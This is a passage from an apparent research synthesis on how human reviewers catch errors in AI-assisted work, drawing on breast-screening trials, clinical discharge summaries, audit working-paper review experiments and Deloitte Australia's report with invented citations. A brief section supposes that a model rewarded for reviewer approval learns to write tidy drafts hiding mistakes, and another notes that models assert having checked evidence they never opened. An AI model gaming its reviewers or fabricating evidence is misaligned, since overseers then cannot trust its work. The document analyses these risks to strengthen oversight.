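The evidence about people is less clear. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, two of the errors were factual and two were failures to recognise an emergency. Fox and colleagues note that physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as factual errors, and suggest that the gap may be specific to machines. Four errors are too few to settle this, especially as a misspelled drug name is easy to overlook too. The Indian surgeons deleted text from drafts 39 times and added something new only 14 times. They may have overlooked omissions, or the drafts may just have been too long.

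### Who knows what is missing

Reviewers cannot find some omissions however carefully they read the documents. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) explore this problem in the discharge of newborn babies from hospital. They analysed 64 Reddit discussions, mostly from nursing and medical forums. They did not observe any AI-assisted discharges or measure how many errors reviewers caught, so their work suggests how such a review could fail but not how often it does.

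In one discussion, a clinician had received a well-written AI discharge summary from another hospital. It listed the patient's new medicines but did not explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant. It also didn't say whether the patient had had a seizure. Everything in the summary could have been true, but the clinician could not tell whether to continue the treatment.

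One parent described how a physician wanted to remove a baby's feeding tube and the nurses successfully argued for one more day. Atiku and colleagues consider a case where an AI writes the discharge summary from notes that leave out the nurses' reasons. A senior physician could compare every sentence with the notes and find nothing wrong, but the nurses who had watched the baby feed would know what was missing. Parents may also know things that the record doesn't show, such as whether they feel able to feed the baby at home.

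The right reviewer therefore depends on where the missing information is:

| Missing from the draft | Where the information is | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| An allergy the patient mentioned | The transcript | Software, or anyone who checks the transcript |
| A warning that a child's symptoms suggest ketoacidosis | Medical knowledge | A physician or suitably trained nurse |
| The reason for an anticonvulsant dose | Possibly only the prescriber's memory | The prescriber |
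| The nurses' reason for keeping a feeding tube | Observation at the bedside | The nurses who cared for the baby |

The method that Fox and colleagues tested applies only to the first row. The child's parent presumably described the symptoms but did not know what they meant, so a list of facts from the message would not include ketoacidosis. A physician might do better to identify the most dangerous explanation before opening the draft, then check whether the draft deals with it. The AI's answer could not influence that judgement, but the physician would spend more time on each message.

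Linking each statement to its source can make checking faster, much as quotations without a verdict helped the fact-checkers in the routing experiment. Several clinicians in the Reddit discussions found such links useful. But links don't help if nobody wrote the reason down, so for the last two rows someone has to ask the prescriber or the nurses.

A hospital could have a baby's bedside nurse read the discharge summary before the physician signs it. The physician is more senior, but the nurse knows more about how the baby feeds. The nurse also needs the power to delay the discharge. In one of the discussions, every nurse on a neonatal unit refused to sign off a discharge that they considered unsafe, and the nurse manager completed the paperwork instead.

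## One or two readers in cancer screening

European breast screening programmes had two people check every image long before AI. Under this system, called double reading, each reader decides whether a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) looks normal or whether to recall the woman for more tests. If the two disagree, a third reader or a panel decides. Double reading is a form of serial review, but the panel can overrule either reader.

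The procedure for double reading varies. In Germany, two radiologists read each image independently, and if either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Some British centres arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, while others also arbitrate when both want a recall, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026).

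Double reading still misses cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which screening found only about 70% of them. Double reading also takes a lot of expert time, although nearly all mammograms, like nearly all cervical screening slides, are normal. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, so programmes have a strong reason to ask which images need a second reader.

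### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial called MASAI used an AI score to decide whether one or two readers should examine each mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

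AI-supported reading worked like this:

1. Transpara, a commercial AI system, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its calibration was meant to put about a tenth of the images at each score.
2. One radiologist read images with scores from 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had to read the image before turning the marks on.
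4. They cleared the woman, recalled her or sent a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.
5. The AI flagged roughly the top 1% of images as extra-high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false.

In practice, 7.2% of the images scored 10. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues added data on interval cancers in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

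| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 found by double reading (95% interval 9% to 51%). It produced only seven more false alarms, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. This reduction seems to include the consensus meetings, because the totals add up almost exactly if each meeting counts as two readings.

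The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, which they did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59), though Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive only.

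The evidence is stronger for sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found. Sensitivity was 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. But this measure leaves out cancers that nobody has diagnosed yet. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, both groups probably started with similar numbers of cancers, so many of the other 65 may have had undetected counterparts in the control group.

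Some of the 76 extra cancers would otherwise have turned up at the next screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them raised the sensitivity but led only to unnecessary treatment. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and the AI group had no more cases of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the type most likely to be harmless, than the control group.

We can't tell from MASAI which part of the arrangement made the difference. Most images had one reader instead of two, but that reader also had a risk score and sometimes marks on the image. The trial had no group with two readers and AI, or with one reader and no AI. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the score so that they would look harder at high-risk images and recall fewer women with low-risk ones. They also suggest that radiologists improved with practice. Among the first 80,033 women, AI-supported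 reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and double reading found 5.1, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. That difference is smaller than in the full trial, which is consistent with improvement through practice but could also be due to chance.

According to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, the trial took place in one country with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Results elsewhere could differ considerably. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies of AI reading alone and finds an average AUROC of about 0.89, but estimates that the AUROC in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. It recommends that programmes test a system on their own images first. Many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, according to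 Lund University.

### Other ways to use the AI

Of the main studies here, only MASAI randomly assigned women to a way of reading.

| Study | What the AI did | How researchers made the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Decided between one and two readers, and marked suspicious areas | Random assignment |
| PRAIM, Germany | Tagged images as normal, and prompted readers who had cleared a suspicious one | Radiologists chose when to use the AI |
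| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Read every image independently, alongside two radiologists | All three read the same images |
| Warren and colleagues, UK | Replaced the second reader | Past images, with new arbitration by real readers |

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites, and every image still had two human readers. The AI tagged 56.7% of the images as normal and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist using the AI software judged one of these suspicious images normal, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The alert appeared only after the radiologist had made a decision, so it could not influence that initial judgment.

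Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader might have caught some. Nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

The overall comparison is less secure. After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 5.7, an increase of 17.6%. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, an increase of only about 8%. The researchers adjusted the rates because some radiologists used the AI software to read the images tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the likely cancers in the control group. They tested their correction in several ways, but random assignment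 would have avoided the problem.

ScreenTrustCAD compared different combinations of readers on the same images. One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with an interval of 0% to 9%. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a study with a more radical design, in which the AI alone cleared low-risk images (scores 1 to 7) and two radiologists read the rest. If a tenth of the images had each score from 1 to 10, 100 women would need 60 readings, compared with 110 under the MASAI rule and 200 under double reading.

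MASAI's 29% increase in cancer detection is unusual. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with 1.03 million screenings and found almost no difference in cancers detected (a ratio of 1.01) or in recalls (1.00). Programmes may therefore do better to expect AI to save time than to detect many more cancers. A UK trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing AI as a replacement for the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

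### When the panel overrules the AI

If the AI replaces a reader, its flags still have to get past arbitration. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, examined what the panel did with each kind of flag among 54,991 women:

| Who flagged the image | Flags | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 5 |
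| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 10 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 283 |

The panel recalled about a third as many women after an AI-only flag as after a flag from a single radiologist, yet found twice as many cancers among them. It may have recalled fewer women because it distrusted the AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* also reports the researchers' suggestion that the cancers only the AI flagged had less obvious signs. Strict selection by the panel could explain why 22% of the women recalled after an AI-only flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% after a single radiologist's flag. But it can't explain why AI-only flags led to more cancers per flag, since rejecting flags can only lower that number. The panel may therefore have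 missed other cancers among the 1,800 AI-only flags it rejected, though only later diagnoses can show how many.

Warren and colleagues used past mammograms from two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up that included later diagnoses. They combined the first reader's original decision with that of a Google AI system. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated cases for this combination and for the original two human readers. The study included 45,602 women and 8,732 arbitrations.

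Of the 136 interval cancers, the first reader or the AI had flagged 44 (32.4%), while two human readers had flagged 21 (15.4%). After arbitration, only 12 (8.8%) and 8 (5.9%), respectively, were still flagged. The AI could therefore have helped find many of these cancers earlier, but arbitration removed most of the benefit. Overall, one reader with AI performed about as well as two human readers, with a sensitivity of 49.2% compared with 48.0%. Both figures are low because they count cancers that appeared up to three years later.

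The panels overruled 93 correct AI flags, but some of these were correct only by luck. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. A panel that looked there and saw nothing suspicious had good reason to reject the flag. In another 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer, so these were clearer missed chances to catch it. In most of the rest, the AI had marked the cancer along with other areas.

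About three-quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, which the panels could see but the AI did not use. An area that had not changed for three years may have looked harmless. Warren and colleagues suggest having the AI use earlier images, showing readers its confidence in each mark and telling them how past cases turned out. They also mention sending the AI's most confident flags straight to recall, but this could add many recalls. In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women with extra-high-risk images, so recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110, though a stricter threshold would add fewer.

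Replacing a reader also creates more work for the panel. Arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the other. If one arbitration takes as long as five readings, total reading time falls by about a third at both centres rather than by half. Warren and colleagues give reductions of 36% and 44%. The AI could not process 8.7% of cases, which would still need two human readers.

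### How often people corrected the AI

A screening programme can succeed even if people rarely correct the AI, for example because the AI is seldom wrong. MASAI's main results therefore can't show how well radiologists caught the AI's errors, but the images the AI rated extra-high-risk give some indication. Radiologists did not recall about 400 of the women with these images. Even if all 82 interval cancers in the AI group were among these women, about 318 had no cancer diagnosed during the follow-up. So roughly four in five or more of the decisions to overrule the AI look right over that period.

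The London study measured this more directly. The panels correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms (73.8%), about 25 for every correct flag they rejected. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* also found that people were willing to disagree with the AI. Second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first reading if that reading came from the AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a person), because the AI raised more false alarms.

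This seems to conflict with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which false AI scores misled even very experienced mammography readers. The difference may be that those readers saw the AI's suggestion while forming their own opinion, whereas a panel or second reader judges an opinion someone else has already given.

Cancers that the AI misses may be harder to catch than its false alarms, much like omissions in a draft reply. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 images that the AI had tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 women to find them, or 95 per cancer, compared with about seven per cancer in the AI group as a whole. Each reading of these images took 39 seconds on average, so reading them all twice would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer found.

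Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged as normal. The AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected and 15% fewer recalls than the control group. But these images may have contained more than 20 cancers. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on an image tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert, so the tag may have led them to overlook some.

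### A small test of escalation

*Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Taiwan. Trained health workers who were not specialists photographed the mouths of 602 people with handheld devices. An AI rated what it found as green (no action), yellow (follow-up) or red (referral to a specialist). Three specialists then reviewed the images independently.

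The AI rated 68 lesions red, and the specialists agreed that 12 were high-risk. They also found four other high-risk lesions, of which the AI had rated one yellow and one green and had not detected two. The AI therefore identified 12 of 16 high-risk lesions, or 75%, with a 95% interval of about 51% to 90%.

The specialists found the other four only because they looked at all 4,283 usable images. If they had reviewed only the red lesions, as in ordinary escalation, they would have seen none of the four, though the yellow one would have received follow-up. Reviewing every image saves no specialist time. A larger programme could have specialists review only the red lesions and a random sample of the rest, but most of the missed lesions would then stay undiscovered.

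Even the three specialists disagreed about 112 lesions, which they settled at a meeting. They could see the AI's ratings throughout, which may have drawn their judgements towards its own and made it look more accurate. The researchers did not systematically take biopsies, so an error that the AI and the specialists shared would not show up in the results. The analysis also left out the 11% of photographs that were unusable. A working programme would have to examine the people in those photographs some other way.

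### Why screening is a favourable case

Reviewers in breast screening have one well-defined decision to make, which is whether to recall the woman. They see the same image the AI analysed, so they can form their own opinion instead of only judging the AI's. By contrast, a nurse checking a draft reply has to consider many possible errors, and the information that would reveal one may not be in the record.

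The readers also had a lot of practice. Of the 16 radiologists in MASAI, 11 read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and all but two had more than five years' experience. Few reviewers of AI-drafted messages have had nearly as much practice at a single task.

Above all, missed cancers often come to light. Sweden's cancer registry let the researchers count cancers diagnosed after a normal result, including those that both the radiologist and the AI had missed. If a nurse approves a draft with a wrong dose, the clinic may never find out, because the patient may recover, go to another hospital or never connect the harm with the message. The clinic could follow up a sample of patients who received replies, but it would probably still miss many errors.

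Even with a registry, the results take years. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and reported interval cancers in January 2026, more than four years after radiologists began using that version of the AI.

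## Layered review in financial auditing

Reviewers in a financial audit have to look for many kinds of error, from wrong sums to unsuitable audit tests. Since the 1990s, accounting researchers have planted errors in audit files to see which reviewers find them. Reviewers have rarely found more than half of the planted errors, but reviewers of different ranks tend to find different ones.

### Who reviews an audit

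An audit tests whether a company's financial statements give a fair picture of its finances. The auditors record their tests and conclusions in working papers, which several people handle in turn:

1. Staff auditors, who are usually in their first few years, carry out most of the routine tests and write them up.
2. A senior auditor reviews the papers and sends them back with notes on what to fix.
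3. A manager reviews them again.
4. The partner reviews the most important judgements and signs the audit opinion.
5. An experienced auditor from outside the team examines the main judgements before the firm issues the opinion.

Ballou's *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review* (1996) reports that the first review is the most detailed and later ones are usually more general. *Workpaper Reviews*, by Bamber and Ramsay, reports that audit managers spend more than half their time reviewing working papers.

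### Mechanical and conceptual errors

Researchers divide the errors in working papers into two types. Mechanical errors are slips that a reviewer can check for with little judgement, such as wrong calculations and miscopied figures. Conceptual errors are mistakes of reasoning, such as using the wrong test or misinterpreting the results of an appropriate test.

Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, planted both types in a file on the investments of a fictional canoe company. Five of the eight errors show the difference:

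| Planted error | Type |
|---|---|
| A proposed correction has the debit and credit the wrong way round | Mechanical |
| The preparer has not signed the working paper | Mechanical |
| The paper doesn't say where the preparer recorded a check of sales prices | Mechanical |
| Bonds are in the wrong accounting category | Conceptual |
| The preparer checked what an investment cost but not what it was worth at year-end, yet marked the valuation step as done | Conceptual |

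Reviewers can find most mechanical errors with only what Osano calls a bounded check. The last error in the table is harder to find because the file looks complete. A reviewer has to notice that the preparer tested the wrong thing.

### What each rank finds

Ramsay (1994) found that seniors were better than managers at finding mechanical errors, while managers were better at finding conceptual ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern between staff auditors and seniors. Staff auditors found mechanical errors more accurately, while seniors did better on conceptual errors.

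Harding and Trotman also combined the results of people who had worked alone. Pairs of one staff auditor and one senior outperformed both pairs of seniors and pairs of staff. To see why, suppose a file contains ten mechanical and ten conceptual errors. In this invented example, a senior finds 60% of the mechanical errors and 30% of the conceptual ones, a manager finds 30% and 60% respectively, and their misses are independent.

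| Reviewers | Mechanical errors found | Conceptual errors found | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One senior | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| One manager | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Two seniors | 8.4 | 5.1 | 13.5 |
| A senior and a manager | 7.2 | 7.2 | 14.4 |

The mixed pair is only slightly better here. But two seniors have similar training and may well miss the same errors, which would make the advantage of mixing ranks larger.

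It is less clear why the ranks differ. One theory is that auditors organise their knowledge of errors differently as they advance. *Understanding the structure of audit workpaper error knowledge* (Harding, 2010) tested this with staff, seniors and managers. Differences in how they organised their knowledge were associated with how well they found conceptual errors, but not mechanical ones. Juniors may find more mechanical errors because they have recently prepared similar papers.

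Detection rates are low even in simplified experiments. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) concludes from earlier research that review rarely finds more than 50% of planted errors. Carrasco's 67 reviewers, accounting students with an average of about seven weeks' audit experience, found only about one error in eight. Their detection rate is a reasonable guide to what a firm's newest staff would find, but a poor one for managers.

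### Specialists outside their field

Audit firms often organise their teams by industry. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, gave seniors and managers working papers from inside and outside their own industry. When the papers came from their own industry, seniors found more mechanical errors and managers found more conceptual ones, as in Ramsay's experiment. Neither rank was effective at finding errors in papers from outside their industry.

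Gold and colleagues report that specialists in this experiment found 75% of common errors in their own industry, but they also cite the experiment as evidence that detection falls below 50% in more realistic conditions. The higher figure is presumably an exception that applies only to specialists working in their own field. If so, a firm would lose much of the benefit of specialist review by assigning a bank specialist to a hospital's accounts.

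The experiment also compared real teams with "nominal" ones. A nominal team is a senior and a manager who work separately, and it gets credit for every error either one finds. Nominal teams found more mechanical errors than real teams both inside and outside their industry, but they found more conceptual errors only outside it.

When they worked in sequence, the two reviewers therefore missed some errors they could have found separately, possibly because managers look less closely at figures a senior has already checked. In the invented example, the senior misses four mechanical errors and the manager finds 1.2 of them on average. If the manager found only 0.4, the pair's total would fall from 14.4 to 13.6. An organisation that tests its tiers separately and combines the scores could likewise overestimate how many errors they catch together.

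### Should each rank look for one type of error?

In *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, Bamber and Ramsay (1997) found that reviewers who looked for only one type of error were significantly less accurate than reviewers who looked for all errors. They tested 39 seniors and 35 managers, half of whom did the specialised review. Professional guidance in the 1990s recommended specialising, which seems sensible if seniors are better at finding mechanical errors and managers at finding conceptual ones, but many firms had everyone review everything.

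In the example above, if the senior looks only for mechanical errors and the manager only for conceptual ones, each at the usual 60% detection rate, they find 12 errors instead of 14.4. Specialising would have to raise both detection rates to 72% to find as many errors as before.

Dividing a check can still work. Pharmacy technicians check whether the right tablets are in the bottle, which is largely separate from whether the patient should take them. But in an audit working paper, a wrong figure may be the first sign of a wrong test, so a reviewer who ignores figures could miss that sign.

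### Supervisors' predictions

A firm that relies on its partners' judgment of who is good at finding errors, instead of measuring detection, may overestimate its reviewers. In *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008) asked partners to predict whether seniors and managers would find particular errors, then compared the predictions with the actual results. The partners were significantly overconfident in their subordinates. Their predictions were less accurate for seniors than for managers, and less accurate for conceptual errors than for mechanical ones. They were no more accurate for important errors than for unimportant ones.

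Reviewers also overestimate themselves. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) reports that staff and senior auditors were equally overconfident in their judgements about errors. Seniority therefore did not give reviewers a better sense of when to ask for help, which is a problem for any system that relies on them to escalate difficult cases.

### How the preparer influences the reviewer

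A reviewer usually sees the preparer's conclusion before forming their own. *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions* (Tan and Yip-Ow, 2001) reports an experiment in which auditors reviewed a memo on whether a client's major customer would pay its debt. Some memos presented the evidence neutrally, and others emphasised the evidence for the preparer's conclusion. Reviewers relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted. Discounting a slanted memo is reasonable, but it protects reviewers only if they can see the slant.

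The order of the evidence can also affect a reviewer's decision. Ricchiute (1998), in *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task*, studied decisions about whether a client could stay in business. A senior made an initial decision and filed the evidence, and a partner then decided from the file. The seniors' own decisions biased which evidence they later recognised, and the order in which they arranged the evidence affected the partners' decisions.

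A memo that covers both sides can also mislead. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos*, used a case from a real client that had suffered fraud. Auditors who had to list the positive and negative evidence for each part of the client's controls thought the controls were more likely to prevent fraud than did auditors who wrote other kinds of memo, apparently because the format drew attention to many minor strengths. The type of memo could also affect the reviewers' judgements. An AI summary that lists strengths and weaknesses might have a similar effect.

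But reviewers also show some skepticism. Ballou cites an experiment by Libby and Trotman in which reviewers remembered more of the evidence against a preparer's conclusion than of the evidence for it.

Ballou's own experiment tested two ways to help reviewers with a common problem, in which an account changes unexpectedly and the preparer accepts the client's innocent explanation. The reviewer has to consider whether an error or fraud could explain the change instead. Reviewers in the experiment, who specialised in financial services, were less likely to accept a wrong explanation if they received a short guide to evaluating tests of such changes, and more likely to accept one if they were instructed to write review notes. When they received both, the effects cancelled out.

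Ballou suggests that writing notes used up attention that the reviewers needed to think of other explanations. Asking reviewers to document every approval of an AI output could therefore make their reviews worse, though the record may be useful later. Having software record which sources the reviewer opened would take none of the reviewer's attention.

### Writing for the reviewer

Preparers also adapt their work to whoever will review it. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) found strong evidence that auditors do this for their reviewers, but they were less aware of others doing it for them. A senior who knows that a manager cares about complete documentation might spend an hour perfecting the cross-references and too little time checking whether the conclusion is right.

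Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, tested how reviewers cope when preparers shape workpapers to persuade them. Whether reviewers found wrong conclusions and documentation faults depended on what the preparer had emphasised, the reviewer's rank and how alert the reviewer was to such tactics. This complicates the pattern of juniors finding mechanical errors and managers finding conceptual ones, because a reviewer's results also depend on who prepared the file.

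Expecting a review can also improve the work. Carrasco cites an experiment in which seniors who expected to discuss their assessment face to face made better judgements but took longer. In Carrasco's own experiment, students with a supposed audit manager in the room found an average of 1.3 of the eight errors, even though they knew this person would not review their work. Students working alone found about 0.75. The statistical evidence was weak, but seating a junior reviewer near a senior one takes little effort.

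Training could teach an AI system to write for reviewers, even though it doesn't feel watched. If developers reward a model for drafts that reviewers approve, and reviewers approve tidy drafts with hidden mistakes, the model may learn to produce such drafts. Reviewers would then have the same difficulty as the managers in the field study, who knew the tactic well but did not always notice it.

### Errors that survive every layer

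Audit regulators inspect completed audits and publish the deficiencies they find. Gold and colleagues cite the US regulator's reports as evidence that errors remain in working papers after a firm's own review. Every serious deficiency in such a report got past the senior, the manager and the partner, and often past the reviewer from outside the team.

Inspectors cannot calculate a detection rate, however, because they see only the errors that remain. Suppose one firm's staff make 100 serious errors and its reviewers catch 90, while another firm's staff make 20 and its reviewers catch 10. Inspectors could find ten errors at each firm, even though the first firm's reviewers caught 90% and the second's caught 50%. The firms may not know their own rates either. Review notes record what each reviewer caught, but Ballou writes that firms destroyed them at the end of an audit because of concerns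 about liability.

Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so inspection results don't represent all audits. Inspectors can also miss errors. A deficiency often means that the auditors gathered too little evidence for their opinion, which is a serious audit failure but doesn't prove that the company's accounts were wrong.

Some errors survive because nobody reviewed the work properly. In a US survey of senior managers and partners, *Inappropriate Audit Partner Behavior* (1996), about 25% had seen at least one inadequate review of working papers. The survey is old, and it didn't measure what share of reviews were inadequate.

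Other problems go uncorrected because a more senior person overrules the one who found them. Mays Business School's *Trying to Get Out From Under Water* (2026) describes how managers and partners who are far from the daily work routinely override seniors. In one case, a senior and a manager agreed that a significant problem called for changes to the audit, but the partner decided otherwise. The partner may have been right. But a test that counts only what the first reviewer finds will overstate what the whole process corrects, as with the panels in breast screening.

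Preparers sometimes discover their own errors after the review, for example while tidying the files. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors at six German firms whether they would report an error that suggested a material misstatement in the client's accounts. For mechanical errors, auditors were more willing to report when their office treated mistakes as something to learn from than when it blamed people for them. They were also more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's, but only in offices that blamed people. Neither difference appeared for conceptual errors.

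### Deloitte Australia's report

In 2025 an AI-assisted report from one of the world's largest audit firms was published with invented sources. The rules on audit review did not apply because it was a consulting report for the Australian government, but it still depended on professionals checking one another's work.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte Australia in December 2024 to review the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited three academic works that did not exist and quoted words that a Federal Court judgment did not contain. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that the corrected version omitted more than a dozen nonexistent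 references and footnotes.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, drew attention to the errors, according to Newsday (2025). The department published the original in July and the corrected version on 3 October, although a note in the corrected version, quoted by Willison (2025), dates the update to 26 September. Deloitte admitted using generative AI and agreed to repay the last instalment of the roughly A$440,000 contract. On 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter to the department's secretary.

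In the auditors' terms, an invented reference is a mechanical error. Anyone with a library catalogue can check whether a book exists, and searching a court judgment for a quotation is easy. Yet whoever approved the report at Deloitte missed the errors, and so did the department, which then published it. It is unclear from the errors whether reviewers checked the references carelessly or not at all. A more senior reviewer might not have helped in either case, since the audit experiments suggest that senior people are worse at finding mechanical errors.

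The person who flagged the problem worked in the field the report covered. This fits Owhoso and colleagues' finding that reviewers do much better inside their specialty, although a single case proves little. Looking up every reference would also have caught the problem, without depending on a specialist happening to read the report.

### When an AI prepares the working papers

All the experiments in this section tested reviewers on work attributed to human preparers. Their broad pattern probably carries over to AI-prepared work, because it depends partly on what reviewers know. A manager understands more about valuing investments than a first-year auditor, whoever prepared the file. The detection rates may not carry over, because they also depend on the signs that a preparer's mistakes leave.

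Carelessness is one sign that a working paper needs a closer look. A junior who misunderstands a test may also leave steps blank or make slips in the figures, but an AI can write a wrong conclusion in a paper that is otherwise flawless. Suppose a reviewer finds 70% of conceptual errors when something else in the paper looks wrong and 30% when nothing does. If half of a junior's conceptual errors come with such a warning, the reviewer finds 50% of them. If only a tenth of an AI's do, the reviewer finds 34%, even though the errors themselves are no more difficult. These numbers are invented, but a firm could measure the real detection rates by planting the same conceptual errors in tidy and untidy papers.

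When a junior auditor writes that a payment matches an invoice, the reviewer can usually assume the junior has looked at an invoice, because making one up would be misconduct, which is rare. A language model can write the same sentence without having opened any document. So reviewers who are used to checking whether the evidence supports a conclusion also have to check that the evidence exists when they review AI work.

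Knowing the preparer may also help reviewers. Asare and McDaniel (1996), in *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity*, compared reviewers who knew the preparer with those who did not. According to Ballou, those who knew the preparer's reputation found more wrong conclusions, but only in complex tasks. A manager can learn over several audits that one junior is weak on leases, but similar knowledge about an AI model could be out of date after an update, because the new version may make different mistakes.

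*Are There Interactive Effects of Subordinate and Client Competence* (2015) found that a subordinate's perceived competence affected the judgements of experienced audit managers and partners. If managers and partners regard an AI tool as highly competent because it never makes arithmetic mistakes, they may trust its accounting judgements more than they should. A firm can use a person's qualifications and past work to decide how closely to supervise them, but it has to test an AI tool on each kind of task.

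AI makes some of the checking easier. Software can redo every sum, confirm that each cited document exists and compare the figures with the source. These checks would catch many of the mechanical errors that juniors now find, and nobody would have to tell human reviewers to ignore them. They would not have caught the canoe company's valuation error, because the cost the preparer checked was a real figure from a real document.

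A manager who sees only the finished paper may not know which tests an AI agent ran or which documents it left out. A Mondaq article on AI controls notes that approving an agent's objective or final result does not mean approving the steps in between. It also distinguishes between a policy that requires review, a review that works, and evidence that a review took place. A partner's approval in the file does not show that anyone compared the paper with the invoices.

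Using AI for routine tests could also weaken future reviewers. Carrasco studied a similar change, in which audit firms send basic tests to distant service centres, so new auditors get less practice preparing them. Students who had first prepared a similar test found more of the mechanical errors than students who had only reviewed one. The difference was clearest when the manager was in the room. Among students working alone, those who had prepared a test found slightly fewer errors overall. The result is tentative, but a firm that gives routine tests to AI could have trainees prepare some of them and see whether they become better reviewers.

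## Testing the tiers in use and reducing review

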